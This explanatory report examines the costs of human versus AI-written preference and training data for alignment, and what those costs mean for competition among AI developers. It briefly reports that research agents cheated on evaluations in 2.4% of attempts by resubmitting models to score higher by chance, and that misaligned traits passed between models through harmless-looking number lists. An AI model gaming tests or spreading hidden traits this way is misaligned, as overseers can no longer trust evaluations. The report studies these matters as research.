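In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that a label cost $0.06 from GPT-4 and $0.67 from a person. The gap has since widened. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter model judge each pair of answers 32 times and took the majority verdict. At July 2026 prices for open models, judging 105,882 pairs cost $1,053, or about one cent each, and writing the conversations with a smaller model added $16. They estimated that crowd workers would cost $1.30 a pair, based on what Anthropic had paid for an earlier dataset.

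Experts cost much more. If an expert needs ten minutes for each comparison and the developer pays $129 an hour, roughly the average Mercor's customers pay, each comparison costs $21.50.

Leading commercial models cost more to use than open ones. Each judgment in the Banerjee experiment took about 670 tokens. At $15 per million tokens, the price of Grok 4's output in 2025, one judgment would cost about a cent, and judging a pair in both orders would cost about two cents.

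| Who makes the comparison | Cost of one | Cost of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, ten minutes at $129 an hour | $21.50 | $2.15 million |
| Crowd worker | $1.30 | $130,000 |
| Commercial model, two judgments at $15 per million tokens | $0.02 | about $2,000 |
| Open model, 32 judgments | $0.01 | about $1,000 |

The developer also has to check whether the model's choices match people's. With the method in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), measuring the rate of agreement to within a range ten percentage points wide takes about 870 human labels, and a range of seven points takes about 1,970. At the prices in the table, 870 labels cost about $1,100 from crowd workers or $18,700 from experts. Checking the open model's work would therefore cost more than the work itself, but less than 1% of the cost of having experts do everything.

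These prices leave out the cost of the human data that made the model a competent judge. Somebody had to pay for that data, even if a developer who uses someone else's open model benefits from it for free.

### What the cheaper labels buy

Banerjee and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on either human or AI-written comparisons, spending the same amount on each. Most of the improvement from AI data came within the first few hundred dollars. No human dataset did better for the same money at budgets up to $1,000, which is unsurprising because $1,000 bought only 769 human comparisons.

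Adding more AI-written data soon stopped helping. One model's success rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79% when the budget rose to $1,000. Human data kept improving the models, and at $13,000, or 10,000 comparisons, it beat the best AI result on helpfulness for two of the three models. On summaries, it never matched the best AI result. A model judged all of these results, which might have biased them towards AI-written data. On a small sample, though, its judgments agreed with those of two people about as often as the two people agreed with each other.

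The type of human data mattered too. Training on one dataset, whose preferences were inferred from votes on Reddit comments, made all three models worse. Free human judgments can therefore be a worse choice than model judgments that cost a cent each. The Reddit result fits poorly with LIMA's success with popular Stack Exchange answers, but Reddit votes also reward jokes and early posting.

### Sending only the hard cases to people

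Simply combining human and AI data doesn't seem to help. Banerjee and colleagues divided $13,000 between human and AI comparisons in several proportions, and the mixtures nearly always did worse than the better source alone. Lee and colleagues also found no benefit from adding AI labels to human ones.

Human labels are more useful when they correct the model's mistakes. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find those mistakes without checking every label. GPT-4o labelled all the comparisons, and a reward model learned from its labels. The researchers then looked for pairs where the reward model gave the response GPT-4o preferred little or no advantage. If the reward model strongly preferred the other response, the label was probably backwards, so they swapped it automatically. People labelled the doubtful cases next to these. A new reward model then learned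 from the corrected labels, with each counted several times, and the process repeated.

Accuracy on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% after people had labelled 6% of the comparisons. On a set of summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after people had labelled 7%. The researchers then used the resulting reward models to relabel each dataset, and trained language models on the relabelled data. The table shows how often a judge preferred these language models' answers to the starting model's.

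| Labels | HH-RLHF | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on random cases | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on hard cases | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

With 6–7% of the human labels, this method did slightly better than full human labelling, perhaps because it filtered out some of the raters' noise. But those labels were essential, as accuracy on HH-RLHF rose only from 75.0% to 75.7% when the researchers ran five rounds without any.

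The saving may be smaller with ordinary raters. Agreement on the original HH-RLHF labels was only about 63%, so a model that predicts 90% of the labels correctly must have learned from more consistent labels. If the method did work as well with experts, they would need to label only the hardest 6% of the 100,000 comparisons. Those 6,000 labels would cost $129,000, the same as having crowd workers label all 100,000.

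A second approach uses a small set of human labels to estimate the model's bias. The developer has the model label the same examples as the people, measures how the two sets of labels differ, and corrects the training accordingly. If there are few human labels, however, the correction is itself very noisy. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, therefore apply only part of it. In their formula, the best share is

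a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the bias from the model's labels, S is the noise in the human labels that the model's labels can't explain, and n is the number of human labels in a training step. Suppose B² is 0.01 and S is 1. With 10 human labels, the developer should apply 9% of the correction, and with 100 labels, 50%. A larger bias also calls for more of the correction. The developer doesn't know B or S in advance, so the method estimates suitable settings during training.

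### Errors that repeat

The textbook calls AI preference data "low-noise and high-bias". In the Banerjee experiment, the judge voted 32 times on each helpfulness pair, and an average of 92% of the votes agreed with the majority. The labels are therefore consistent, but extra votes can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time, just as extra human raters can't correct a mistake they all make. A second model trained on similar data may not help much.

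Some biases in AI labels are easy to measure. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, their largest model chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, and their smallest did so in 56%. Averaging over both orders corrects for this bias. Errors of knowledge are harder to fix. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports that AI labels were much less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open questions, so they were least reliable where a wrong answer takes the most work to detect.

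### Training a model on its own answers

A model can supply much of the material for correcting its own behaviour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise ways to make small open models do better on tests for ten kinds of failure. The agents could not use data from a stronger model. In 74% of the 1,601 methods they tried, the training data drew on the small model's own answers. To reduce flattery, for example, they nearly always trained the model on its own answers in which it had not given in to the user.

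The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test the agents had never seen. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the team paid human researchers $150 an hour for ideas.

The same team then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the harder task of improving an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. About 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, brought the early version to 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. This is a strong result for so little data, but Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same audit, while Anthropic's full training had to cover much more than ten failures. The early version had also already learned from some alignment data.

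Training a model on its own answers can also strengthen its existing faults, as Chen and colleagues note about one related method. Faults can pass between models through data that looks harmless to a human reader. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on those lists, developed the same preference. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

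The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different base models, so it is a particular risk for developers who use one version of a model to write data for another. Using a different model should help, although it may introduce visible faults of its own into the text.

### Does repeated training on AI text ruin models?

A separate worry concerns models that learn from the output of earlier models over many generations. Suppose a phrase appears in one of every million sentences, and a model writes a million sentences to train its successor. The chance that the phrase appears in none of them is

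(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%

A model trained on another model's text never sees the rare phrases missing from that text, so it is unlikely to pass them on. Common phrases survive, and the text becomes more uniform with each generation. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this effect, called model collapse, in *Nature* in 2024. Oxford Languages' *Human-curated vs AI-generated language data* (2026) compares it to photocopying a photocopy and warns that smaller languages deteriorate faster.

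The main reply is that developers keep their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues found that errors kept growing when each generation's text replaced the previous text, but stayed within a limit when the new text was added to the original. In the example, the rare phrase would still be in the human-written text, so the next model could learn it again. Oxford Languages also recommends mixing the two kinds of text, but it sells human-curated data, so it has an interest in the advice.

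This reply is convincing for a developer who keeps a good archive, but new human text is becoming harder to separate from AI text. In a sample of Common Crawl pages, Pew Research Center found that words typical of AI writing rose from about 12 per 10,000 words at the start of 2023 to 26 at the start of 2026. Some of that increase could come from people picking up AI's writing habits. Either way, scraping no longer reliably yields text that only people wrote, which makes older archives more valuable.

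Collapse is less of a threat in post-training, where a developer may generate only one round of data from a fixed model, but it can still happen. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* cites a case in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed after training with Constitutional AI.

### What people still have to do

Somebody has to choose the principles. Writing 16 sentences costs almost nothing, but deciding what they should say is harder. Bai and colleagues chose theirs in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and thought a larger group should redevelop them for real use. A model that can apply a rule about medical advice hundreds of thousands of times still can't decide how much risk a patient should be free to take.

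People are also needed when a model can't predict what its users would want. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) studied preferences from people in many countries. Pretrained models represented liked and disliked answers differently, but the difference shrank or vanished after standard alignment training. An aligned model may therefore judge answers poorly for groups whose tastes differ from those of the original raters.

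Fixing this can still take little human effort. Galatolo and Beloucif trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity, using 500 labelled comparisons, then used it to label up to 50,000 more. On standard datasets, training with these added labels usually worked better than training on the 500 comparisons alone. At $21.50 each, 500 expert labels would cost under $11,000.

Evaluating the most capable models will probably take more human work than evaluating small ones, because no stronger model is available to judge them. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024), Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved that a judge no better than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of true labels needed. The cheap AI labels that work well for a small model therefore help a leading developer much less in measuring its newest model's accuracy.

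Finally, an automated researcher can only improve what people can already measure. Chen and colleagues' agents relied on existing tests for all ten failures, and 2.4% of their attempts involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. A new kind of failure has no test yet, so a person may have to notice it first, perhaps while reading through several days of a model's work, and then work out how to recognise it again.

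## How large is the tax?

A leading AI developer in 2025 probably spent about $50 million on human data that served only alignment, or roughly 0.25% of what OpenAI spent on research and development (R&D) that year. The figure rises to as much as $1 billion under higher assumptions and other ways of splitting the cost of data that serves both alignment and capability. No developer publishes this number, so the estimate combines vendors' prices, leaked budgets and some guesswork.

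### What a million words cost

| Text | Assumptions | Cost per million words |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped web text | FineWeb's test models and generous salaries | about $0.23 |
| Model-written text | $15 per million tokens | $20 |
| Printed books, bought and scanned | $20 for 70,000 words | about $290 |
| Licensed forum posts | Google's $60 million a year to Reddit, for 75 billion words | $800 |
| New text at the minimum wage | $3.85 an hour, 1,800 words an hour | about $2,100 |
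| Books in Anthropic's settlement | $1.5 billion for 482,000 books of 70,000 words | about $44,000 |
| Licensed books | HarperCollins's $5,000 for 70,000 words | about $71,000 |
| Licensed news | News Corp's $250 million, for 1.1 to 6.6 billion words | $38,000–230,000 |
| New text by experts | $129 an hour, 500 finished words an hour | about $260,000 |
| New text of encyclopaedia quality | Britannica's $32 million for 40 million words | $800,000 |

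The speed in the expert row is a guess that allows some time for research and revision. An expert who finished only 160 words an hour would cost as much per word as Britannica did.

The most expensive text costs over three million times as much per word as the cheapest, but developers need far less of it. The 27,540 demonstrations Meta collected for Llama 2 would come to about 8 million words, assuming 300 words each. They would cost $2.1 million at the expert price, slightly less than the cost of the test models and salaries behind FineWeb's 11 trillion words.

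A price per word is also the wrong measure for much of what developers now buy. A rater who compares two answers writes almost nothing, and most of the work in an RL environment goes into its software and its grader. Annual budgets and comparison counts are more useful for estimating those costs.

### Did human data cost more than computing?

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang added up the 2024 revenues of labelling vendors such as Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox. They compared the total with the cost of the compute used to train six models released that year: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Grok 2, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3. The vendors' total revenue was 3.1 times the compute cost.

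The two totals don't cover the same activity. The revenue total includes vendors' sales to carmakers, governments and AI developers with no model among the six, such as Google. The computing total covers only each model's final training run, as Zhu and Kang say in a footnote. It leaves out earlier experiments and unreleased models.

Those omissions are large. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute, the computing it used to develop models rather than to serve customers. Epoch AI derived this figure from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released or announced. Scale and Surge together took in about $1.9 billion from all their customers that year, less than half of what OpenAI alone spent on R&D compute.

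The split between final runs and other research is uncertain. For GPT-4.5, the largest of the models, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip hour, which gives a range of $130 million to $1.2 billion. The $5 billion also depends on how OpenAI spread its research computing costs over several years, which the reports did not specify.

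Data from two Chinese developers suggests that OpenAI's small share of R&D compute for final training runs is not unusual. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute when they went public in January 2026, and Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares it with the estimated cost of their final runs. Final runs took 9.6% of R&D compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, or 12.2% at MiniMax without its video models.

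If the developers of the six models divided their computing as OpenAI did, Zhu and Kang's ratio becomes

3.1 × 0.096 = about 0.3

so labelling cost about 30% as much as R&D compute. Z.ai's share gives 38% and MiniMax's gives 70%. All three percentages are still too high, because the vendors' revenue still includes sales to everyone else.

Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024. That can't be true of the whole market, because it would mean the world spent only about $21 million on labelling in 2023. Nathan Lambert, who works on post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, put Meta's post-training bill for Llama 2 alone at $10–20 million in Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025* (2025). Zhu and Kang attribute most of the growth to Mercor, which had very little revenue in 2023, and don't expect such growth to continue.

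Their two case studies are more convincing but concern a narrower question. MiniMax trained its M1 model with reinforcement learning on about 140,000 examples, using about $500,000 of computing. At an assumed $100 per example, having people write the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, needed $360 of computing and 600 examples, which would have cost $60,000 at the same price. Even at $10 per example, the data would cost about 3 times as much as the computing for M1 and 17 times as much for SkyRL-SQL.

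These ratios apply to a team that already has a capable model and wants to improve it with a known method. For that team, human data could easily be the largest expense. But MiniMax as a whole spent $142 million on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so even $14 million of data would be a tenth of that. MiniMax may also have generated some of the examples with a model, in which case it paid much less.

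### What developers budget for data

OpenAI's data budget has leaked at least twice. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* relays a forecast that OpenAI would spend $500 million on training data "this year", falling to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade. The article presents this as a forecast for 2025 or later, but the documents are older. *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026* (Weinberg, 2024) reported the same projected loss on 9 October 2024. PC Gamer also repeats that OpenAI had burned through $340 million, which The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show* dates to the first half of 2024.

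PC Gamer's revenue figure also fits 2024 better than 2025. It gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $4 billion, but according to TechSpot, OpenAI earned $13.07 billion that year and $3.7 billion in 2024. "This year" therefore almost certainly means 2024.

The earlier forecast had data spending falling, but a later one, reported by the news site ForkLog, has OpenAI's spending on experts and RL environments rising from about $1 billion in 2025 to $8 billion by 2030. The two forecasts may cover different purchases, since "training data" could include licences and "experts and RL environments" probably doesn't. But the growth in vendors' sales since then fits the later forecast much better.

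*OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (The Decoder, 2025) puts OpenAI's expected bill for training compute at over $9 billion in 2025 and up to $19 billion in 2026. Barber and Denain use nearly the same figures for OpenAI's R&D compute.

Estimating Anthropic's spending takes more guesswork. Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the year from September 2025. Its compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), but this includes the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that about 60% of Anthropic's computing bill went to R&D in 2025. If that share still held in 2026, Anthropic was spending about $11 billion a year on R&D compute.

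| Developer and period | Human data | R&D compute | Data relative to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $500 million (forecast) | $5 billion | 10% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $1 billion (planned) | about $9 billion | 11% |
| Anthropic, year from September 2025 | $1 billion (discussed, environments only) | about $11 billion | 9% |

The close agreement is partly luck, because each data figure is a plan or a forecast rather than a record of spending. Anthropic's R&D share may also have fallen. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier. Its computing bill was less than four times as large, so it was probably using a larger share of its chips to serve customers. If only 40% went to R&D, the last figure would be 14%. Still, a ratio of about one to ten seems far more plausible than three to one.

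Data is a smaller share of all R&D spending, which also includes salaries. OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on R&D in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot, so the two data budgets were about 6% and 5% of that spending.

The Chinese companies' accounts show the most they could have spent on data. Z.ai had $48 million of expenses other than compute and staff in the first half of 2025, equal to 26% of its spending on R&D compute. MiniMax had $86 million in nine months, or 61%. These expenses would include payments to data vendors, along with marketing and everything else the companies bought.

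Spending on computing is still growing quickly. Anthropic's bill for chips and data centres came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, more than in the whole first half of the year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026). The $8 billion that OpenAI forecast for data in 2030 would be only 16% of that 2026 commitment, and its computing bill in 2030 will probably be much larger.

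Unlike computing time, data can also be reused. OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites, at about $20,000 each, to train an agent that uses a browser, and it can reuse them for later models, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. At that price, 300 copies would cost $6 million, or $2 million per generation if three generations of models used them. An annual budget can therefore overstate the cost of the new data behind one model, although tasks lose most of their value once a model has mastered them.

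### How much of the data serves alignment?

Meta reported collecting 1.4 million preference comparisons for Llama 2. Their cost depends almost entirely on the assumed price of each one. jmamath's *The Economics of Alignment* uses $0.30 to $0.67, while Lambert gives $5 to $20 for a human comparison and less than a cent for AI feedback.

| Assumed price per comparison | Source of the price | Cost of 1.4 million |
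|---|---|---|
| $0.30–0.67 | jmamath | $420,000–940,000 |
| $1.30 | Banerjee and colleagues, for crowd workers | $1.8 million |
| $5–20 | Interconnects | $7–28 million |
| $21.50 | An expert for ten minutes at $129 an hour | $30 million |

The lowest prices exclude project management and quality control, so they are probably too low for a commercial model. In another post on Interconnects, Lambert thought Meta had likely spent $10–20 million or more on the preference data alone, which works out to $7 to $14 per comparison.

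Only a small part of this spending went to safety. Safety examples made up about 10% of the largest mixture that Meta tested. If they accounted for the same share of Lambert's $10–20 million estimate, they cost Meta $1–2 million. In LIMA, the share was only 1.3% (13 refusals among 1,000 training examples).

For the next generation, Llama 3.1, salaries may have cost more than data. Lambert estimated that its post-training cost over $50 million, with a team of about 200 people and a similar amount of preference data to the previous generation. At an assumed $300,000 each, 200 people would cost $60 million a year. Some of them worked on safety, and their pay is part of the development tax but not a cost of human data.

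Open post-training projects can avoid buying human data. Lambert estimated that Tülu 3, one such project at the Allen Institute for AI, cost over $1 million even though the team bought none. The team went without partly because open groups could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million, according to *Tülu 3*, a post about the project. Such projects still depend on human data that other people paid for.

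The 10% figure from Llama 2 is probably too high for a current developer's whole data budget. Meta collected Llama 2's data in 2023, when most of the money went to rating chatbots' answers. By 2026, the largest orders were for data on professional skills such as software engineering, which a developer with no interest in safety would also buy.

The share of data that serves both purposes is harder to judge, and no developer publishes it. Medical and legal rubrics serve both, as does some of the work of closing loopholes in RL environments. A plausible range is perhaps 10% to 40% of the budget.

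### Low, middle and high estimates

The middle estimate starts from the $1 billion OpenAI planned to spend in 2025, and the low estimate from the $500 million it forecast for 2024. The high estimate starts from $2 billion, which is what each of five companies would have spent if insiders' guess of a $10 billion market was right. The incremental rule counts only data used solely for alignment, while the stand-alone rule also counts all the shared data.

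| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget for human data | $500 million | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Share that serves only alignment | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Share that serves both | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| **Incremental tax** | $5 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| **Proportional tax** | $50 million | about $210 million | about $710 million |
| **Stand-alone tax** | $55 million | $250 million | $1 billion |

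In the middle column, data used only for alignment costs $50 million and shared data costs $200 million. A developer who cared only about alignment would spend $250 million, and one who cared only about capability would spend $950 million. The proportional tax is 1,000 × 250/(250 + 950), or about $208 million.

The middle figures are 0.3%, 1.1% and 1.3% of OpenAI's $19.18 billion of R&D spending in 2025. The lowest figure in the table is 0.03% and the highest is 5.2%.

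The incremental tax depends most on the share of data that serves only alignment. With the other inputs at their middle values, raising that share from 1% to 10% raises the tax from $10 million to $100 million, while raising the budget from $500 million to $2 billion raises it from $25 million to $100 million. The share of joint data has no effect on the incremental tax. The stand-alone tax depends most on the budget, then on the share of joint data. The choice of rule also matters, since the stand-alone tax is five times the incremental one in the middle column.

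The incremental figures assume that an unaligned rival would buy the same shared data. But the rival might get the same medical and legal ability from $20 million of model-written text, while the careful developer still needed people to judge when an answer was too risky. The rival would then save $180 million, and the middle estimate of the tax would rise from $50 million to $230 million, or 1.2% of R&D spending. This could affect the estimate more than any error in the safety-only share, and such a saving becomes more likely as models get better at writing training data for professional work.

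AI feedback could also lower the tax. If people had to label only the hardest 6% of safety examples, as in the RLTHF experiments, the $50 million would fall to about $3 million plus a small computing cost. That estimate is optimistic for a leading developer, because it has no stronger model to judge its newest one.

The other forms of curated data would add little to the total. A thousand licensed medical and legal books would cost $5 million at HarperCollins's price, and ten test models for a pretraining filter cost $600,000 at the scale of *Alignment Pretraining*. Even if a large developer spent ten times as much on testing filters, the two items would add only $11 million to the middle estimate.

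Leike's guess for InstructGPT was much higher, at 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. Only the highest figure in the table reaches the bottom of that range. Much of the gap arises because Leike counted far more than human data and included work that made the model useful as well as safe. His guess therefore resembles a stand-alone charge. If most of that cost stays about the same as models grow, as Leike expected, it would also be a much smaller share of a $19 billion R&D budget than it was of GPT-3's development cost.

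## Do these costs leave safe development to a few firms?

These costs probably don't leave safe development to a few firms. Safety data is a greater burden for a small developer than for a large one, but a small developer usually runs out of money for computing first. Vendors still sell to most developers who can pay, and differences in safety between developers' models seem to come more from the developers' priorities than from the price of data.

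### A fixed cost weighs less on a large firm

A dataset costs the same whether a thousand people use the finished model or a billion. Suppose two firms each need $5 million of safety data and earn $20 a year from each user.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 1 million |
| Revenue | $2 billion | $20 million |
| Safety data | $5 million | $5 million |
| Safety data per user | $0.05 | $5 |
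| Safety data as a share of revenue | 0.25% | 25% |

Skipping the safety data saves a large firm 5 cents per user and a small firm $5. If a rival of the same size skips the data, a large careful firm can ignore the difference, but a small one has to charge 25% more than the rival, absorb the loss or drop the data too.

Growth doesn't remove this advantage, because using data doesn't deplete it. A firm with more users needs more chips to serve them but no more training data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas cite work by the economists Jones and Tonetti showing that this property creates increasing returns to scale.

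However, the computing needed to develop a model is also a fixed cost, and a much larger one. If each firm spends $50 million on computing, the large firm pays 50 cents a user and the small one pays $50, which is more than twice its revenue. The small firm couldn't afford to build the model even if safety data were free.

The argument is stronger for a firm that starts from a free open model. It might spend only $200,000 on computing, so $5 million of safety data would be by far its largest expense. But it can instead download free comparisons such as HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, and use a model to label another 100,000 pairs for about $1,000.

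### Can the leaders keep suppliers to themselves?

A vendor that spends $5 million making a dataset and sells it to ten developers can recover its cost by charging each of them $500,000. If one developer buys exclusive rights, the other nine have to commission their own. Sellers of RL environments charge four or five times as much for exclusivity, which rich firms can more easily afford.

Exclusive licences for text seem to be rare. In Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's table of 24 major deals, News Corp's five-year contract with OpenAI is the only licence marked as exclusive. The other exclusive entries are purchases of companies. News Corp has since licensed news to Meta as well, so the OpenAI contract did not keep all of News Corp's text from rivals. A long contract without exclusivity does little to shut out competitors, because the owner can license the same archive to them too.

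Buying the supplier could be more effective. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The stake carried no voting rights, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Rivals still worried that Meta might learn what they were working on.

Google, Scale's largest customer, had paid it $150 million in 2024, about 17% of Scale's revenue, and planned to spend $200 million in 2025, according to Reuters figures in Verdict. Google now planned to leave and began talking to Scale's competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft and xAI were also looking to pull back. OpenAI's chief financial officer first said the company would keep working with Scale, but within days OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing the work out. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025)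 reports OpenAI's explanation that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of its data and that OpenAI had already been moving to vendors with more specialised experts. Mercor was one of those vendors.

Scale's revenue was just under $1 billion in 2025, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). That was more than the year before, and Scale AI (2026) called it the company's biggest year ever, but it was only about half of what Scale had expected. The company shifted investment from data labelling to AI applications for businesses and governments. In July 2026, it hired a former Google Cloud executive as CEO (Dina, 2026, *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*). In early December, it cut dozens of jobs in the team that serves AI developers. Scale had not completely broken with those developers, as the team's customers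 still included OpenAI and Google (Faisal, 2026, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*).

The deal hurt Scale more than it hurt Meta's rivals. An annotation vendor's main asset is its access to skilled people, and those people can sign up with another vendor the same week. If a developer bought the only good archive of medical case notes, its rivals would find that much harder to replace. Meta's rivals also had several other vendors to choose from, but they might not after a few more purchases.

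Chinese developers may be making similar investments. In *AI 数据公司凶猛* ("The ferocious AI data companies"), Huang and Wang (2026) relay reports that Alibaba was leading a funding round of about $300 million for UniPat, a data vendor less than a year old, and that Tencent was taking part. If both invest, neither can easily cut the other off from UniPat, but a smaller Chinese developer would have no such protection.

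### What the revenue figures show

The best-known evidence that data costs exclude poorer firms is Kandpal and Raffel's comparison of replacement cost with revenue at ten developers. They conclude that if the law required payment even at these low rates, only the wealthiest companies could still train leading models.

That conclusion holds for the cost they describe, but no developer pays it. The table compares three different costs with OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion.

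| Bill | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Having FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens written at the minimum wage | $24 billion | 184% |
| Human data OpenAI planned to buy in 2025 | $1 billion | 7.7% |
| Data that serves only alignment, middle estimate | $50 million | 0.4% |

Kandpal and Raffel also compare a one-time cost with a single year's revenue. A developer could use the same text for several generations of models, and spreading the $24 billion over five years would bring the annual cost down to 37% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. That would still be ruinous, whether or not the developer was careful.

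The last row matters more for smaller firms. For a company with a hundredth of OpenAI's revenue, $50 million would be 38% of annual sales. A company of that size would probably spend closer to the low estimate of $5 million, which would be unpleasant but affordable at about 4% of sales.

Recorded deals also point to a small group of buyers, though they are better evidence of who announces purchases than of who can make them. Of the 73 deals Jia and colleagues examined, OpenAI was a buyer in 24, Google in six and Perplexity in three, which together make up 45%. Eight buyers were undisclosed. OpenAI and Google are the buyers whose contracts reach the newspapers, and Perplexity was still a young company when it signed its deals.

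### What the authorities have said

Competition authorities have worried about data only alongside other inputs to AI. In July 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission, the US Department of Justice, the European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority warned in a joint statement that a few companies might come to control the main inputs, which they listed as specialised chips, computing, large amounts of data and technical expertise. They did not rank these inputs.

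In May 2025, the US Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of a report that considered payment for training. The release came one day after the Trump administration fired the Librarian of Congress and one day before it reportedly fired the head of the Office, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025). The Office thought that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied dataset would "often be transformative", which favors fair use but doesn't guarantee it.

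The Office wanted the government to let the licensing market develop. AGORA's *Copyright Office Part 3 Generative AI Training Pre-Publication Version 2025* (2025) summarises the Office's position as preferring voluntary deals to compulsory licences. Where voluntary deals don't work, the Office suggested considering extended collective licensing, in which an organisation that represents many authors can also license the work of authors who never joined, usually unless they opt out. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the Office would consider compulsory licences only after a clear market failure, and that it recognised how hard it would be to license everything a large model needs.

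Voluntary licensing suits large developers best. A newspaper group will spend months negotiating with OpenAI for $250 million but has little reason to do so with a start-up that can offer $50,000. An extended collective licence would help the start-up more by letting it get the same text from one office at a published rate.

### Newer and Chinese developers are buying too

Mercor's customers include the newer American developers Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to Qiezi. This shows that new developers can buy expert data, but both companies are well funded, so it doesn't show that developers with little money can afford it.

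The Chinese market is a better test. *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026) relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Forbes got the figure from two entrepreneurs, who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* ("The hidden world of large-model data"; Z Finance, 2026) puts China's core budget for advanced training data at 1–2 billion yuan, or roughly $150–300 million. The two estimates may cover different purchases, but either is large enough to show that American developers have no monopoly on expert data.

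Some vendors sell the same standard dataset to several buyers, which spreads the fixed cost. The gains can also be large relative to the price. Mercor says its specialists prepared 1,928 tasks to train a large open Qwen model, and the model's success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16% to 27%. At the usual $200 to $2,000 per task, the training tasks would cost about $390,000 to $3.9 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

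Checking the quality of purchased data has its own fixed cost, however. Z Finance describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through several subcontractors until the price fell to 1.5 to 3 yuan an item. The first 5% of the delivery was careful work and the rest was padding. To catch this, large Chinese developers now train test models with and without each vendor's data, and they blacklist vendors whose data doesn't help. A developer that can't afford to train test models has to judge a vendor by a sample of its data.

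American politicians may close this market for reasons unrelated to its economics. Guancha's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* ("Only 2% of revenue comes from China, and US politicians still won't stand for it", 2026) reports that Congressman Michael McCaul wants vendors to choose between US government contracts and Chinese customers that the Pentagon has linked to China's military. Two House committees have asked Congress to examine the sales. Fenkell writes in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (2026) that Scale has long refused to sell to Chinese developers and wants other vendors to do the same. Scale's competitors would lose the most revenue from such a rule.

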